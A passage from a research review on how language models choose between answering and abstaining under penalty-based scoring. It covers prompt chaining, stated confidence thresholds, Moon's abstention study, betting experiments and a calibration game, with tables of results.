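The gamble is easier in another way, because the model can read the probability off the puzzle and doesn't have to estimate its own chance of being right. Wu and colleagues think that the models have each of the necessary skills but do not combine them unprompted. Their remedy, which they call prompt chaining, uses three separate requests:

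1. The model answers the question without seeing the payoffs.
2. It sees the question and its answer, and states its confidence in that answer.
3. It sees the question, the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and decides whether to submit the answer or refuse.

Chaining had a large effect under high penalties. The scores below are averages over the six models at (1, −8), in points per question.

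| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no payoffs | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs and option to refuse | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate requests | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not help consistently. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed separate requests. At (1, −8) on GPQA, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 with the ordinary payoff prompt to −0.52 with chaining, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from −1.41 to −0.23.

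As with RiskEval, part of this gain could come from refusing more often overall, which seems to be the case for GPT-4o-mini. Chaining raised its GPQA score at (1, −8) from −4.27 to −0.97, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.12 at (4, −1), where the model should never refuse. An automatic classifier found expected-value calculations in only about 10% of its chained replies at (1, −8), so better arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

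GPT-4o's results are better evidence that a model's confidence can guide its decisions. On MMLU at (1, −8), it scored −0.12 when it answered everything, −0.08 with the ordinary payoff prompt and 0.33 with chaining. Refusing everything would have scored 0, and refusing at random would have scored between −0.12 and 0, so 0.33 means that GPT-4o mostly refused the questions it would have got wrong. When the payoffs favored guessing, chaining barely lowered its score.

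On GPQA, however, GPT-4o with chaining scored −1.12 at (1, −4) and −0.05 at (1, −8). A larger penalty can improve the score only if the model answers fewer questions. GPT-4o probably gave many answers a confidence between 80% and 89%, which is enough to answer at the smaller penalty but not at the larger one. If so, it followed the rule and lost points at (1, −4) because too many of those answers were wrong.

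The two ways of splitting the task also give a rough check on whether payoffs distort confidence, because the model can see the payoffs when it states its confidence in the single prompt but not in the chain. At (1, −8), average calibration error was 0.34 with the payoffs visible and 0.31 without them on GPQA, 0.20 both times on MMLU, and 0.21 with and 0.27 without on MedQA. The error was not consistently higher or lower with the payoffs visible, which agrees with RiskEval's flat confidence, although the two procedures also differ in other ways.

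Chaining lowered the average scores under (4, −1) and (8, −1) because the models refused some questions on which guessing would have raised their scores. In such cases, the researchers advise removing the option to refuse.

### Why the two studies differ

RiskEval found almost no response to penalties, while *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found a partial one. Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and RiskEval included no Claude models. In the second paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals on GPQA rose by 40 percentage points between the most lenient and the harshest payoffs, while GPT-4o's rose by 6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 4. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that paper's refusal rates would also look nearly flat.

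The size of the effect also depends on how much the scoring rules differ. The 40-point rise compares a rule with no penalty for mistakes to one with no reward for a right answer. When the penalty only doubled, from 4 to 8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals rose from 16% to 22%. RiskEval's larger penalties are also harsh, but it always rewards a right answer, so it never tests a case where answering is pointless whatever the model believes.

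The prompts also differ. Wu and colleagues tell the model to maximize its score and list refusal as one of two choices, with its own letter. RiskEval's standard prompt asks for the model's "best answer" and mentions abstaining only in the list of scores. Other experiments suggest that such details can matter more than the penalty. In the small open models tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, while the stated threshold made almost no difference. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an instruction that worked for GPT-4o rarely made Gemma 3 27B abstain until the researchers paraphrased it.

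*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) varied the penalty and the instruction separately in six newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The study took multiple-choice mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly on every try, removed the correct option and allowed the model to abstain. Across penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, each model's rate of choosing a wrong option varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Telling the model to abstain if no option was valid had a much larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the payoffs, and 9.1% of the time with this instruction.

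This is good evidence that wording matters but weak evidence that models ignore penalties. Once the correct option is deleted, abstaining is the best choice under any penalty above 0, so a model that detects the deletion should behave the same whatever the penalty's size. In a more direct comparison in *I-CALM* (2026), how often GPT-5 mini chose to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for a wrong answer.

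RiskEval's more explicit prompt told models when to abstain and still changed almost nothing, so wording is probably not the whole explanation. Neither study ran the other's prompt on its own models, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the prompts and how much from the models.

### Whether stated confidence is the real belief

Both studies treat the confidence a model writes down as its estimate of the chance that it is right. Wang and colleagues had to rely on this figure because they lacked token probabilities for several of their models. They acknowledge that a model's internal probability might differ from the figure it writes and might fit its decision to answer better. If a model writes 67% but its internal probability is 95%, then answering at a penalty of 10 is consistent with its belief, and the error is in the stated figure.

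GPT-5-nano on GSM8K may be an example. At penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 81%. Going by that confidence, it should have abstained on nearly every question. It answered nearly all of them and, because it was right more than 90% of the time, did slightly better than the outside threshold would have (0.005 against 0.002). By the researchers' measure, only 2.1% of its decisions were consistent with its confidence, even though the decisions were sound, because the stated confidence was too low.

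This possibility weakens the measures that compare decisions with stated confidence, but not the scores, which depend only on the penalties and on whether the answers were right. On HLE, GPT-5-nano lost heavily by answering questions it could have declined without penalty. If its hidden confidence on those questions was above 91%, it was badly overconfident. If its hidden confidence was closer to the 51% it stated on average, it had a reason to abstain but answered anyway.

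## Scoring rules that state a confidence threshold

RiskEval leaves the model to work out the answer threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a prompt that states the scoring rule and the resulting threshold alongside the question. The model then only has to compare that threshold with its own chance of being right.

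### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

The proposal comes from an argument about why models invent facts, first made in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The preprint compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. The 2026 paper proves that guessing on such an exam has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being right and a blank never earns a point.

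Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that a few extra tests of uncertainty won't help while the main benchmarks still reward lucky guesses.

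Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

### The open rubric

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions count. In their version a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, so the answer threshold is simply t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into

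1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

A reward of t for abstaining therefore creates the same incentive as an error penalty of t/(1 − t). The researchers preferred the reward version because it makes the threshold easier to see.

At t = 0.75, the added text tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and says that abstention counts as 75% correct. The prompt therefore contains both an instruction and a stated reward, and a model could follow the instruction while ignoring the reward. At t = 0, the text tells the model never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

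One argument for open rubrics is that if benchmarks gave credit for abstaining, developers would no longer gain by releasing models that guess, even if current models ignored the added text. The other is that the text tests whether a model can be more cautious when errors would do more harm. For example, inventing the capacity of an elevator does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

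GPT-5-mini reacted strongly to the instruction never to abstain. It declined 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The extra answers covered about 62% of the questions but added only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of them were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The model had therefore mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, which is good evidence of discrimination even without the instruction.

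### Four frontier models

The main case study used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all the SimpleQA questions with no rubric and then with the rubric at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives scores per question on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0. For the first column, Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the answers given without a rubric.

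| Model | No rule in prompt, penalty 1 | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more at higher thresholds, and the scores imply a minimum abstention rate. Without a rule, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and scored 0.05, so it must have got about 44% wrong and declined 7%. At t = 0.9, it can hardly have got more than 50% right, which was its accuracy when told never to abstain. With at most 50% right, a score of −1.34 means that it got at most (0.50 + 1.34)/9, or about 20%, wrong, so it must have declined at least 30%. The same calculation gives a rise from about 4% to at least 32% for Grok 4, and from about 33%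 to at least 38% for Claude Opus 4.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, the minimum is only 4%, compared with about 1% without a rule, so its abstention rate may have changed very little.

None of the four models abstained nearly enough. At both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all of them would have scored higher by declining every question. At t = 0.9, where models were told to answer only with 90% certainty, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Right answers can only raise a score, so GPT-5's −1.34 means it answered at least 1.34/9, or 15%, of the questions wrong. The corresponding minimum is 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro.

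The questions are hard by design. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the set, the original selection favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4. Difficulty limits the maximum score, but it can't force a score below 0, because a model can always decline to answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had answered only the questions it got right, it would have scored about 0.71 at every penalty.

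The same study suggests that the models could have chosen better when to abstain. In a separate condition, each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With no rule in the prompt, this raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, while stating the rule raised it only to 0.18. Checking for agreement also produced a higher score than stating the rule for Gemini 3 Pro (0.52 against 0.46), and about the same score for the other two models. The check requires extra requests, but it uses only the model's own answers and its judgement of whether they agree.

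Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as evidence of strong overconfidence. As with RiskEval, though, the models might instead have accurately estimated their chances of being right but failed to act on those estimates.

### The reply format and the threshold

Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, designed *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* to separate these two explanations. Moon argues that to follow a stated threshold, a model needs to treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. The November 2026 study tests each requirement on 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models come from four recipes (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from the trivia set TriviaQA and half from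 PopQA, which ranges from famous subjects to obscure ones.

With the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording at t = 0.75, all 12 models scored below 0 on the penalty scale, between −0.23 and −1.08. Moon then added the line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The table shows abstention rates, in percent, for some of the models on the 500 questions used for this comparison. It also includes three of the other open models Moon tested.

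| Model | Rule only: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | Rule and "I abstain" line: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 models | 24 / 20 / 19 | 93 / 91 / 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 / 70 / 68 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8 / 4 / 3 | 82 / 76 / 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 / 54 / 59 | 88 / 89 / 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 / 17 / 19 | 63 / 66 / 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 / 36 / 37 | 97 / 98 / 98 |

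Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the 12 models' average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it, though a stricter threshold should have raised abstention or left it unchanged. Abstention has little room to rise when it is already at 93%, but four of the other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 points.

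Added to a bare question with no scoring rule, the "I abstain" line raised average abstention from 4% to 54%. Other changes of wording at t = 0.75 also had large effects. The rule led to 20% abstention in its original form, 24% when restated as a penalty of 3 points, and 35% in a paraphrase that offered 0.75 points for "I don't know", although the incentive is identical in all three. Asking for an answer of a few words cut abstention to 9%, while a sentence that permitted "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold raised it to 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, and Moon could not fully separate the two effects, but these last two results suggest that naming the reply accounts for most of the increase. *I-CALM* found that models respond to a reward for abstaining, which seems to conflict with these results. Moon suggests that both can be true if models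 respond to whether abstaining earns anything but respond little to how much it earns.

### Decisions that no fixed belief could produce

Moon also followed each question across thresholds, because individual decisions can change while the average stays flat. If a model following the rule declines a question at t = 0.5, it must put its chance of being right at 50% or less, so it must also decline that question at 0.75 and 0.9. If a model declines at 0.5 but answers at 0.9, no single estimate of its chance of being right can justify both decisions.

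Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99. They affected 13.5% of the questions on average, ranging from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3. A model that abstained at random 70% of the time, close to OLMo 3's rate, would show reversals on about 71% of the questions. OLMo 3 was therefore much more consistent than chance, but it still often contradicted itself. The low figures for some other models are weaker evidence of consistency, because a model that nearly always answers has few chances to contradict itself.

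With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%. The final OLMo 3 model then behaved as if nearly every answer had less than an even chance of being right. That belief is possible, but it is too pessimistic for many of the questions. At t = 0.5, Moon could use the models' own token probabilities to pick out an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those were right.

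The reversal counts depend on what qualifies as abstaining. Many replies hedged at length but never plainly declined, so Moon had a language model, Qwen3-30B, classify them. It agreed with Moon's reviewed labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for a simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". Under that program, reversals stayed common in the three OLMo 3 versions, at 32% to 54%, but fell to 2.3% or less in every other model because the program missed nearly all of their abstentions. The result therefore holds under both methods only for OLMo 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids this ambiguity by requiring the exact reply "IDK". Judging by Moon's results, though, specifying the reply could itself change how often a model abstains.

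Another limit is that Moon recorded only one reply per prompt, always taking the model's most probable next token. In a smaller check, the final OLMo 3 model answered 100 questions five times each with random sampling at t = 0.75, and it made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them. Many of its choices were evidently close, so changing a number in the prompt may have been enough to change the decision. Some reversals could come from this instability rather than from misreading the rule. Moon also notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's belief about its answer, which the design cannot rule out.

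### Giving the model its probability of being right

The most informative test in the study doesn't require the model to judge its own accuracy. The prompt gives the model a question, its earlier answer, the probability that this answer is correct, and the scoring rule, then asks whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

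Moon stated seven probabilities for each of 50 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to the letter that meant "give the answer". When the threshold t rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the correct decision changes at stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, but not at 20%, 40% and 95%. The score is the drop in the probability of giving the answer in the first group, minus the drop in the second. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

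The 12 models averaged 0.037, and the final version of OLMo 3 scored highest, at 0.093. Moon also estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final OLMo 3 model, this probability was 55% at t = 0.5, 64% at t = 0.75 and 68% at t = 0.9. It rose by 13 percentage points, but under the rule it should have risen by 40. For the final Tulu 3 model, it fell from about 11% to 5%.

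A model that fails here is not applying the rule, so its response to a stated threshold can't reveal its self-knowledge. Two such models might react to a higher threshold in the same way even if one could recognise all of its mistakes and the other none of them.

This reading is less certain for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave about as much weight to their own P(True), the probability they assign to the answer being true, as to the number in the prompt. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the number in the prompt, so its weak response is the clearest evidence of a failure to apply the threshold. The scale is also strict, since a model with all its switching points in the right place would score only 0.22 if its probability of answering rose gradually around them.

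Arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, at least for Tulu 3. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the question was included. Similarly, the larger models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* handled a gamble with closed boxes almost perfectly but handled exam questions badly.

Two of the other open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on the probe, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could use a probability that someone gave them, but they either formed no estimate of their own or did not use it to decide.

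### A threshold applied to P(True)

The 12 models' P(True) carried some information about which answers were right, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.83. Their written confidence was much less useful as it stood. Eight of the 12 stated at least 90% confidence for at least 93% of their answers, although the models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them.

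Moon therefore tried making the decision outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did with stated confidence. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers every question under the instruction never to abstain.
2. A statistical correction, fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, converts P(True) into an estimated chance of being right.
3. A program passes on the answer only if that estimate exceeds t.

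Coverage can't rise with the threshold under this procedure, and it fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The table compares how much each method gained over always abstaining, on the scale where abstaining earns t. The last column shows what a model would gain by answering exactly the questions it gets right.

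| Threshold | Models' own decisions, "I abstain" line | External threshold on P(True) | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At 0.5, the external threshold scored clearly higher than the models' own choices because it led to more answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods scored almost the same as never answering. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, choosing them by P(True) was not clearly better than the models' own choices, which were right 81% to 84% of the time. So a model can be selective about what it answers even if the stated threshold has no effect on it.

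The external rule also needs marked answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining. The correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but did well at t = 0.5. Without correction, P(True) was too high, and applying a threshold of 0.75 to it also scored worse than always abstaining.

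### From small open models to frontier ones

Moon gave the final versions of the four open recipes 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. Tulu 3, for example, abstained on 24% of questions at 0.75 and 22% at 0.9. This flat response does not carry over directly to other models. The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o also abstains more when its instructions state a higher threshold, though not by the right amounts.

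Scores can hide how different the models are. At t = 0.9, OLMo 3 scored −1.17 on these questions, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (−1.50), GPT-5 (−1.34) and Grok 4 (−1.19) on the full SimpleQA set. This is only a loose comparison because the question sets and graders differ. OLMo 3 got its score by abstaining on 86% of the questions. At t = 0.75, it answered 24 of the 200 questions and got them all wrong.

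Size probably accounts for part of the gap. In all three model families that Moon tested at two sizes, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and from 0.01 to 0.25 between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. OLMo 2 32B also scored 0.33 under the original rule at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining. But how often it abstained barely changed with the threshold, so this family still did not respond as frontier models do at 32 billion parameters.

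Another difference is that the frontier models could reason before answering, while Moon's main models had at most 256 tokens for the whole reply. An open reasoning model, OLMo 3 Think, abstained on 35% of 100 questions at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of those abstentions were replies that ran out of tokens, so this test is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

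A rise in average abstention also doesn't establish that GPT-5 compares each answer's chance of being correct with 90%, because it may instead be treating a higher number as a request for general caution. Checking each question for reversals and supplying the probability would both help distinguish these explanations, but Moon's versions of the two tests cover only open models.

Frontier models also differ in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight newer models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct option was present, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while its ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. The Claude models abstained 36.1% to 48.5% of the time, and the Gemini models 6.0% to 6.4%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by at most 11.1 percentage points. Because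 baseline abstention rates differ so much, one model's response to a stated threshold may not predict that of another model from the same company.

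## Bets with play money and scored confidence games

Researchers can learn more about a model's confidence from a bet than from a stated threshold, which shows only whether the model answered or abstained. If a model can stake anything from 1 to 100,000 coins, the size of the stake may show how sure it is, even though researchers don't ask for a probability. Other experiments ask for the probability directly and award points for it. In both designs, the model usually sees its results as it goes along, so an improvement might come from this feedback rather than the promised winnings.

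### Betting on other models' answers

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) describes a small, preregistered pilot study of such bets. The models judged other models rather than themselves, so the pilot can show how models use stakes to express confidence, but not how well they know their own abilities.

Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which answers were right. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name or answers. The questions came in four rounds of 25, so each predictor made 150 predictions per round. After each round, the predictors learned which answers had been right. Each predictor completed all four rounds three times with bets and three times without, for a total of 5,400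 predictions per condition.

In the runs with bets, a predictor started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. It won the stake if the prediction was right and lost it otherwise.

The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. The p-value was .089, so if bets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Even a clearer gap would be hard to attribute to the promised coins, because the betting condition differed in other ways. The model's goal was to build the largest possible bankroll instead of to make correct predictions, it had to include a stake in its output, and it received a running balance after each round. The prompt also called it an "expert gambler and forecaster" instead of a "careful forecaster".

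The results by round help to separate the promise from the feedback.

| Round | Accuracy without bets | Accuracy with bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

In round 1, when the predictors had been promised winnings but had not yet seen any results, they did slightly worse with bets than without. By round 4, they had improved by 12.0 percentage points with bets and 2.9 points without. Todasco suggests that a changing balance makes mistakes harder to overlook. This may be so, but nearly half of the difference in improvement comes from the lower starting point with bets.

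Much of what the predictors had to learn was also simple. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, while Gemma 2 2B got 22% and Claude 3 Haiku got 38%. Always predicting that the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong would have been correct 86.2% of the time, more often than the predictors were in either condition. The predictors followed this rule more closely when they were betting. They expected Gemma 2 2B to be right 29.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% without bets.

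### What the size of a stake shows

Larger bets were right more often.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–39,999 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco considers this the main finding, since a plain "yes" or "no" looks the same whether the model is 55% or 95% sure. But the table pools all four rounds, and both balances and accuracy rose over time. Suppose a predictor had divided its whole balance equally among the 150 bets in each round. With the study's average balances, it would have staked about 6,700 coins per bet in round 1, when accuracy was 75.3%, and about 28,700 in round 4, when accuracy was 87.2%. This would have produced much of the gap between the second and third rows, even though the predictor staked the same amount on every prediction within a round.

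The largest bets are better evidence, because 168 of the 170 were right. The timing of the bets can't explain this, since no run with bets had an accuracy above 89.3% in any round. The predictors must have picked out some of their safest predictions. The pilot can't show whether a stake reveals more than an ordinary percentage, because predictors in the runs without bets weren't asked for a confidence figure.

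### The best way to bet

The prompt told the model to maximize its bankroll. Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. At even odds, a stake of s coins earns on average

q·s − (1 − q)·s = (2q − 1)·s.

A coin therefore earns 0.2 on average when q is 0.6, and 0.9 when q is 0.95. To maximize expected wealth, a bettor should put the maximum on the surest predictions and the minimum on the rest. In round 1 that means nine bets of 100,000 coins, one of 99,860 and 140 of a single coin, for a total of 1,000,000. Spreading the money among equally sure predictions doesn't reduce expected wealth, but putting 5,000 coins on a doubtful prediction does when a surer one could take them without exceeding the maximum.

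Ten winning bets of this kind would have nearly doubled the balance in round 1, but the average balance rose by only about half. One of Qwen's runs did reach about 2.0 million coins after round 1. In another run with the same prompt, Qwen bet one coin on every prediction in round 1 and raised its bets only in round 2.

More cautious bettors have a reason to vary their stakes. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow fastest over many bets, a bettor with probability q of winning an even-odds bet stakes the fraction 2q − 1 of their money, which is 20% when q is 0.6 and 80% when q is 0.9. Todasco compares Qwen's behaviour to this rule, but the rule maximizes long-run growth rather than the expected final balance, and the prompt did not mention risk. Varied stakes are therefore evidence that a model is surer of some predictions than others, but not that it is following the stated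 goal.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap outside betting games. Capable models state probabilities that are informative about their beliefs, but they don't always act in ways that fit both those probabilities and the instructions in the prompt. In weaker models, the threshold for acting also shifts between wordings that should be equivalent.

Stakes are a still less reliable measure of confidence when bets are not at even odds. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models bet on football matches against a bookmaker. Grok staked more when it was more confident (a correlation of 0.85), but Claude had a weak tendency to stake less (−0.20). Claude put more money on outcomes that it considered unlikely but underpriced. That can be sensible, since a 30% chance is a good bet at odds that imply 20%, but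 those bets tended to lose.

### Bets on a model's own answers

*MIRROR* (Jason Wang, 2026) tested self-assessment by having 16 models answer questions and then bet between 1 and 10 points on each of their own answers at even odds. The calculation above applies here too, but is simpler because there is no shared budget. A model should bet 10 points whenever it thinks its answer is more likely right than wrong, and 1 point otherwise.

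Wang converts each bet into a probability, with 10 points counting as 100%. This makes a model look badly overconfident if it correctly believes it has a 60% chance and makes the best possible bet. The average Brier score was 0.315, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time, but a model that bet optimally could also score poorly. Wang acknowledges that the betting rule is not strictly proper. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) avoids the conversion by asking for a bet from 0 to 100 that represents the model's chance of winning a debate. But this bet is just stated confidence that the prompt asks the model to think of in dollars.

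MIRROR includes a control that Todasco's pilot lacks. For three models, Wang replaced the bet with a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and kept the rest of the reply format the same. Accuracy averaged 56.6% with no required format, 60.6% with the rating and 70.7% with the bet. It would be surprising if betting imaginary points raised accuracy by ten percentage points, since promised money had almost no effect on average accuracy in the Wharton test and the payment experiment.

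There are reasons to doubt this gain. The rating figure covers all 200 sampled questions, while the other two cover only about 125 of them, so the sets may differ in difficulty. The paper also describes the bet inconsistently, as 1 to 10 points in the prompt but as a choice between high and low in the dataset description. The control compares only accuracy, though a more useful comparison here would have been whether the bets separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did.

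### The credence calibration game

A scoring rule can fix the problem with even-odds bets by giving the model its best expected score when it reports what it actually believes. *Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) adapts a 2012 game that trains people to state honest probabilities, and scores models on their confidence in their own answers. A later version of the paper calls the method REHEARSE.

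In the later version, a model plays 50 rounds of four-option questions. Each time it chooses an option and states a confidence c. Its score is

30 × log₂(c / 0.25) if the answer is right, and

30 × log₂((1 − c) / 0.75) if it is wrong.

A confidence of 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right, scores 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Higher confidence adds more points for a right answer but subtracts more for a wrong one, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. This logarithmic rule is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

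In one sample game, Llama 3.1 8B chose B with 80% confidence when the correct answer was A. It scored 30 × log₂(0.20 / 0.75) = −57. If B had been right, it would have scored 30 × log₂(0.80 / 0.25) = +50.

The model got 65% of the questions in that game right, and its average confidence was 83%. Suppose its chance of getting this particular question right was also 65%. The table shows what the model would have earned by reporting different levels of confidence.

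| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score at a 65% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | +41 | −33 | +15.3 |
| 80% | +50 | −57 | +12.7 |
| 99% | +60 | −187 | −26.7 |

After each round, the model gets the correct answer, its score, running total, accuracy and average confidence, and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The researchers then put the full record of the game before new questions. They tell the model to adjust if its confidence was too high or too low, and to think step by step. They offer no points for the new answers, so the prompt includes past scores but no promise of a reward.

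### Results by model

Fang and colleagues tested the game record and the step-by-step reasoning separately and together. They drew five samples of 500 questions from each of three question sets, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K. The table averages the results across the three sets. Each cell gives the calibration error (lower is better), then AUROC (higher is better).

| Model | Plain prompt | Game record only | Reasoning only | Both |
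|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 / 0.565 | 0.474 / 0.606 | 0.231 / 0.656 | 0.176 / 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 / 0.558 | 0.412 / 0.651 | 0.151 / 0.663 | 0.118 / 0.672 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.159 / 0.721 | 0.149 / 0.692 | 0.179 / 0.737 | 0.139 / 0.701 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 / 0.720 | 0.080 / 0.684 | 0.104 / 0.712 | 0.087 / 0.684 |
| Average | 0.311 / 0.641 | 0.279 / 0.658 | 0.166 / 0.692 | 0.130 / 0.677 |

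The full method cut the average calibration error from 0.311 to 0.130, but reasoning alone cut it to 0.166. Reasoning did this mostly by raising average accuracy from 63.5% to 77.8%, closer to the models' high confidence. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 85.1%.

The game record did not improve the answers. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the record alone and 77.4% with the record and reasoning. But the record lowered calibration error in every model, by 0.010 to 0.060 without reasoning and by 0.017 to 0.055 with it.

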